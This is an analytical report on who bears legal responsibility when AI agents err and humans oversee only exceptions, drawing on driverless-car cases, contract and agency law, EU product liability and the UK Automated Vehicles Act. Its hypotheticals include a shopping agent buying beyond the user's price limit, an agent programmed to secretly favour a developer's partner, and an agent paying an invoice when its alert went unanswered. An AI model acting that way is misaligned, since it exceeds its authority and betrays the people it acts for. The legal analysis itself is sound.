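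Those 18 cases show that Vasquez was breaking a rule that Uber enforced when it caught someone, but also that Uber knew its drivers were looking at their phones. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to the driver's supervisor. These measures give drivers a stronger reason to watch the road than the remote possibility of prosecution, and they take effect before anyone is hurt.

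### Which facts moved responsibility

Whether the human monitors were blamed depended most clearly on the information they had. The Therac-25 technicians were not blamed because their screens showed that no dose had been given. Vasquez was blamed, and she had a clear view of Herzberg for several seconds, with enough street lighting to see her. The Three Mile Island operators had poor information, which should have reduced the blame on them more than it did, but the press had settled on human error before experts explained the problems with the control room.

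The NTSB measured sight lines and braking distances to find out whether an attentive driver would have had time to stop. If not, it would have been much harder to name Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The experiment on manual mode suggests that the public may be less careful to consider whether the human had time to react.

Training tends to count against the overseer. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummies imitating people stepping into the road, and she had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, so it was hard to argue that she did not know what to look for. But the training did not prepare her for the boredom of monitoring a car that nearly always drove correctly, and the NTSB criticised Uber for failing to address that risk.

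Warnings protected companies less in the recent cases than in the older case, *Goldsmith*, where a line in the manual helped the autopilot manufacturer. Tesla had been telling drivers since at least 2015 to keep their hands on the wheel, yet the jury assigned it a third of the fault. The correct rule on Air Canada's website did not help the airline. These cases involved different laws and different kinds of harm, so they do not establish a trend. But a provider would be unwise to assume that a warning such as "always check the agent's work" will transfer all of its responsibility to the user.

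The design of the overseer's role influenced civil liability and the investigators' findings, but it had little effect on criminal charges. The Miami jury made Tesla pay for how it had designed and presented Autopilot, and the NTSB criticised Uber's staffing and supervision. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators should ask whether the role given to safety drivers is reasonable. Google gave up on cars that hand over to a human in difficult moments because it could not make the handover work. The wholesaler could also ask whether the reviewer's role is reasonable before it gives one person 585 alerts a day and puts her name on every payment.

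## How can accountability be assigned when humans handle only exceptions?

When the workshop's agent sends €8,400 to a fraudster, the fraudster rarely repays it, so somebody else has to bear the loss. The law can put the loss on the person who was watching, the firm that used the agent or the company that built it. Those parties can also divide it in advance through a contract or insurance. The choice affects behaviour because whoever expects to pay has the strongest reason to prevent mistakes.

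| Model | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault of the overseer | The overseer or, more often, her employer | She had a duty to check, and a careful person would have prevented the loss | Closer checking, but also needless refusals |
| Responsibility of the deployer | The firm that used the agent | The agent was acting for that firm | Tighter limits and fewer risky uses |
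| Product liability | The provider | A defect in the product caused a kind of damage that the law covers | Safer design and prompt updates |
| Contract or insurance | Whoever agreed to | The contract or policy covers the event | Whatever the terms reward, but less care from anyone with full cover |

### When the overseer was careless

Courts judge carelessness by comparing a person's conduct with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula, under which skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

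Suppose the workshop pays 1,000 invoices a year and receives one false €8,400 invoice every five years. Phoning a supplier to confirm its account takes five minutes of the bookkeeper's time, worth about €3. The expected loss on an average payment is €8,400 ÷ 5,000, or €1.68, which is less than the call costs, so she is not careless to let ordinary payments through without phoning. But suppose the agent alerts her to the 20 payments a year that go to a changed account, and the false invoices are always among them. Then one alert in 100 involves a fraud, and the expected loss is €84 per alert, so ignoring one to save €3 is careless.

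The formula also applies to the owner. She could have the agent block every payment to a changed account until somebody phones the supplier. That would cost about €60 a year in phone calls and prevent an expected loss of €1,680. If she never set this rule, she was careless too, even though she wasn't watching the payments.

The burden of a precaution depends on the overseer's workload. The wholesaler's reviewer, who gets 585 alerts a day, can phone one supplier only by leaving several other alerts unopened, so the call costs far more than €3.

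Even a careless overseer rarely pays the whole loss, because her employer normally has to compensate outsiders and many countries limit how much the employer can recover from her. German courts, for example, generally don't hold an employee liable if she was only slightly careless, and they divide the loss if she was moderately careless. Few overseers could cover a large loss themselves; a bookkeeper, for instance, could rarely afford to repay the loss from a large fraud. Blaming mainly the overseer also gives the provider less reason to improve its alerts.

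### When the deployer answers for its agent

Contract law already tends to hold the deployer responsible. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that UETA generally binds people to what their "electronic agents" do, even if nobody reviewed the deal. In one of the law firm's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for more than twice that. The user may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the agent's developer.

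The Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, takes a similar approach, though it has no legal force until a country enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system to take it, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. An unexpected result alone does not change this attribution.

An optional article limits when the other side can rely on an unexpected result. For example, when the workshop's sales agent offers a €1,400 table for €14, the buyer cannot rely on the offer if the workshop could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known it was a mistake.

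This model is simple for outsiders, who need only show whose agent it was. It also gives the deployer, which decides what the agent can access, a reason to set limits. But a nine-person workshop cannot inspect a language model or stop the supplier from changing it. Gardhouse and colleagues call the division of responsibility among many companies the "many hands" problem, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. When the workshop alone bears the loss, the provider has a reason to improve the agent only if customers can tell a safe product from a risky one.

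### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

In law, an agent is someone, such as a purchasing manager, who acts for another person (the principal) within agreed limits and owes that person loyalty. In *Governing AI Agents*, law professor Noam Kolt applies this law and the related economic theory to AI. He identifies three familiar problems: an agent may know more than its principal, have discretion that instructions cannot fully control, and serve somebody else's interests.

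The usual remedies for problems with human agents are monitoring, penalties and pay that rewards good work. Kolt argues that these may fail for software that makes decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people cannot interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility, for example, requires ways to identify agents and trace what they do.

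Agency law has most to add on loyalty. Proskauer points out that a developer could program a shopping agent to favour a partner's goods even if they are poor value for the user. If the law treats the agent as the user's tool, the user is still bound by the purchase. A human purchasing manager who took secret commissions would have to hand them over to the employer, and a court or legislature could impose a similar duty on the developer.

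Software is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone, own money or be sued. The remedies available against a disloyal human agent therefore cannot be used against it. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, and Proskauer warns that a program is not a legal agent just because the industry calls it an "agent".

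An employer is usually liable for an employee's actions only if the employee did something wrong, which can depend on what the employee knew or intended. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour instead. They argue that replacing a person with software should not reduce the care a company owes. Similarly, under UNCITRAL's model law, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a party from the consequences of breaking the law.

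Agency law can also limit when a user has to pay. A principal can usually refuse a deal that exceeded the agent's authority if the other side had no good reason to think it was authorized. The shoe shop knew nothing of the $100 limit, so this rule would not help the buyer. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes payment protocols that send a shop the limits of an agent's authority. A shop that received the limit and charged £250 anyway would have a much weaker claim. UNCITRAL's optional article would probably lead to the same result without treating the software as a legal agent, which suggests that lawmakers can borrow rules from agency law without settling what an AI agent is.

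### Undoing a mistake made with somebody else's agent

Section 10 of UETA covers mistakes people make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose an American furniture shop sells chairs through an AI agent. A customer means to order 1 chair but types 11, and the agent charges her at once. Section 10, which the Arizona Legislature enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets her undo the order if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

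Once she discovers the mistake, she must also promptly tell the shop that she made it and did not intend the order, and take reasonable steps to return the chairs. She must not have used them or benefited from them in any other way, so she is too late if she has already seated guests on all eleven.

The shop can protect itself with a screen that displays "11 chairs, $2,200" and asks the customer to confirm. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) adds that a customer who could have corrected an error but chose not to has arguably accepted the deal. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the shop cannot avoid the rule by stating in its terms that customers are responsible for all errors.

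The rule gives companies a good reason to build a control, but it does not require the control to work. A confirmation screen that most people click through still counts as an opportunity.

Section 10 covers only a person's own mistake when dealing with someone else's agent. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it too broadly, as allowing people to cancel purchases by a shopping agent that gave them no chance to correct an error. If the customer typed 1 and the shop's agent changed it to 11, the general law of mistake would apply instead. Section 10 would not help the workshop either, because its own agent made the mistake.

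### When the provider's product is defective

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Nannini and colleagues list the new directive among the laws that providers of agents must consider alongside the AI Act.

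The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The provider of an agent therefore counts as a manufacturer, and a company that supplies a defective component, such as the language model, can be liable too. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply necessary security updates.

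An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be hard when only the company understands the software. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk agent without a working stop control might be presumed defective on this ground. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

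The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can avoid liability by blaming a human monitor. Suppose an agent that controls a care home's heating scalds a resident after an employee ignores its alert. If the agent was defective, the employee's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the resident. If the resident had ignored the alert herself, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation. According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

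The directive has a large gap for agents that handle money, because only people can claim under it, not companies. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data that is not for professional use. A family could claim for photographs that an agent destroyed, but PocketOS could not claim for its database. The workshop could not claim for the €8,400 either, however bad the agent was, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

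A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies for carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's carelessness had led to what the AI system did. Claimants would still have had to prove that the defendant had been careless.

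Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims. The withdrawal matters most to people whose harm the product rules do not cover, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a defective hiring agent. The proposal would have made little difference to the workshop, because it did not cover contract claims and the workshop's agent is probably not high-risk.

### Sharing the loss by contract or insurance

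The workshop's best way to hold the provider accountable is usually through their contract, but the provider normally writes it. Proskauer found that developers of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to cover claims arising from the products' use. Courts can refuse to enforce extremely unfair terms, but a small firm can't rely on this. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms that businesses could use instead, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

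A contract could make the provider pay if the agent gave no alert, and the workshop pay if somebody ignored one. It should also limit false alarms, or count an alert only if the agent holds the payment until somebody answers. Otherwise the provider could avoid ever paying by having the agent flag all 1,000 payments, and the bookkeeper would need about 83 hours a year to phone about each one.

Insurance can compensate the workshop without a dispute over who was careless, but an owner with full cover has less reason to keep a list of checked accounts. Insurers can counter this by making the workshop pay the first part of each loss, or by requiring a phone call before any payment to a changed account. The phone call requirement could leave the workshop without cover if its bookkeeper ignored an alert.

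### Britain's answer for self-driving cars

Britain has set out in unusual detail who is accountable when a vehicle drives itself and a person handles exceptions. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because it needed constant monitoring by a safety driver.

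To authorise a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and conditions, so a car might qualify on motorways but not in city streets. The safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

While an authorised feature drives the car, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she commits no offence because of how the car drives, such as by speeding. She remains responsible for being fit and qualified to drive, for unpaid tolls, and for where she chooses to leave the car. She loses her immunity if she deliberately tampers with the car to use the feature outside its approved conditions.

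When the car needs her, it issues a transition demand, a request to take control within a set time. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- she can perceive the demand, including if she has a disability
- she has long enough to prepare and take over
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime
- it alerts her again when the time ends
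- it deals safely with the situation if she does not respond.

Once the time runs out, she can be liable for what happens next. However, she keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to handle her lack of response safely, for example if she has fallen asleep and the car drives into roadworks instead of coming to a safe stop. She needs to produce only enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

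The Act also covers the moments after she takes over. If the car's earlier driving leads to an offence, she is not liable as long as her own driving meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the legal standard. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. If a vehicle commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator's staff could handle exceptions from a control room, but the vehicle cannot depend on them to intervene immediately in the driving.

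The government relies on information from these companies, so giving it false safety information or withholding required information is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if somebody dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Senior managers who consent to the basic offence are also guilty of it.

Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an earlier law, from 2018, made insurers responsible for compensating people hurt in accidents involving automated vehicles. Victims therefore do not have to wait for a court to decide which company was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident.

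Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains.

| Part of the scheme | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compensation by insurers under the 2018 law | In force |
| Permits for automated taxi and bus services | In force since 15 May |
| Ban on calling unapproved vehicles "self-driving", "driverless" and similar terms | Starts on 7 January 2027 |
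| Safety principles | Consultation on a draft closed on 9 September |
| Authorised companies, transition demands and licensed operators | Not yet in force |
| The user's immunity | Not yet in force |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves the safety principles. The UK government (2025) expected the full Act to take effect from the second half of 2027. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. Nobody therefore knows yet how courts will apply the immunity.

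The Act does not apply to software agents, but the workshop could copy the transition demand. The agent would send the bookkeeper an alert wherever she is, keep paying undisputed bills, remind her at the deadline and leave the €8,400 unpaid if she didn't answer. The rest of the Act is harder to copy because nobody authorises invoice agents for particular tasks or requires insurance for them, and there is no agreed equivalent of a careful and competent driver for all the jobs agents do.

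### What accountability needs inside a firm

Legal rules can determine who pays for a loss, but they do not ensure that anyone in the firm can prevent it or explain it afterwards. Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight takes deliberate effort. Organisations have to assign it to particular people, train them, and give them time, resources and clear responsibilities.

Each agent needs a named owner who answers for what it may do and how many alerts it sends. The owner should usually be a manager who can change both, not the person reading the alerts. The British Act lets the government require companies to nominate an individual responsible for safety information. That person must agree to the role, and has a defence if she took all reasonable precautions. A firm could likewise let an agent's owner refuse the job if she lacks the budget or authority to do it properly.

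The overseer needs the authority to stop the agent without asking first, and the firm has to be able to function while the agent is off. Perez proposes non-AI fallbacks for when a stop fails. These would also make it easier to press stop, since pausing the agent for an afternoon disrupts little if, for example, the bookkeeper can still pay wages by hand.

The reviewer also needs enough time and information to judge each alert. The owner can set a limit in advance, such as 20 alerts a day, and have the agent hold any further payments until the next day. If the queue grows, the owner can see that the firm needs another reviewer or a better filter, a problem that hurried approvals would hide.

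The log should record when each alert appeared, what it displayed, how many others were waiting, and what the reviewer decided and why. It should also show who set the alert rules and staffing levels. A log of only the reviewer's clicks would show her mistake but not the conditions in which she made it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that existing standards for financial audit trails need updating for the logs of AI agents that make purchases.

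People who halt work need protection when a stop turns out to be unnecessary. In the workshop's example, 99 of every 100 alerts about changed accounts are false alarms, so a bookkeeper who is criticized for each one will soon stop raising them. Under EU workplace safety law, when there is serious and imminent danger, workers who cannot reach a superior must be able to take appropriate steps, and must not suffer for it unless they were careless. The rule covers only danger to people, but a firm can promise the same protection to staff who stop payments. It should judge a stop by what the person knew at the time.

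### One payment, two versions

In one version of the €8,400 payment, the agent alerts the bookkeeper at nine o'clock that the timber supplier's account number has changed. She sees the alert but does not respond, and the agent pays at noon. In the other, the agent raises no alert, and she finds the payment in the log the next day. In both versions the bank fails to recover the money. The table assumes that she had time to check the alert.

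| Model | Alert ignored | No alert raised |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of the overseer | The bookkeeper was probably careless, but the workshop is likely to bear most of the loss | She was not careless; the owner may have been, if she kept no list of checked accounts |
| Responsibility of the deployer | The workshop bears the loss | The workshop bears the loss |
| EU product liability | No claim, because it is a company's financial loss | No claim, for the same reason |
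| Contract with the provider | A weak claim, unless the provider promised that the agent would wait for an answer | A stronger claim, if the provider promised to flag changed accounts |
| Insurance | The insurer may refuse if the policy required a phone call | The insurer pays its share if the workshop met the policy's conditions |
| A rule modelled on the Automated Vehicles Act | The provider answers, because the agent paid without a reply | The provider answers, because the agent never asked |

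The workshop also still owes the real supplier €8,400, unless the supplier's carelessness helped the fraudster. The supplier delivered the timber, and its claim to payment doesn't depend on whether an alert appeared on somebody's screen. The workshop could therefore pay €16,800 for one delivery.

The alert matters a lot in judging whether the bookkeeper was careless, but much less in deciding who pays. Her silence also does not justify the agent treating no answer as permission. If she had clicked "approve" after a clear warning, the workshop would have little claim against the provider. A log showing that she had 200 other alerts that morning would shift the criticism from her to whoever set her workload.

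The outcome could also depend on what the bank did. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account and warn the payer of a mismatch, although businesses can opt out for batches of payments. A bank that wrongly failed to check may have to refund the payment. If the bank sent a warning but the agent's software never passed it to the bookkeeper, the workshop would have good evidence against the provider. A further dispute could arise if the payment exceeded what the workshop had authorised the agent to do, a risk that Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls a critical legal question.

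For a firm like this, the fairest arrangement is probably for the workshop to pay the supplier immediately, then recover the €8,400 from the provider if the agent raised no alert or paid without receiving an answer to one. The workshop should bear the loss if somebody approved the payment after a clear warning. The bookkeeper should answer to the owner for ignoring an alert she had time to check, but she should not have to repay the money. No current EU law imposes this arrangement, so the owner would have to negotiate it before connecting the agent to the bank.
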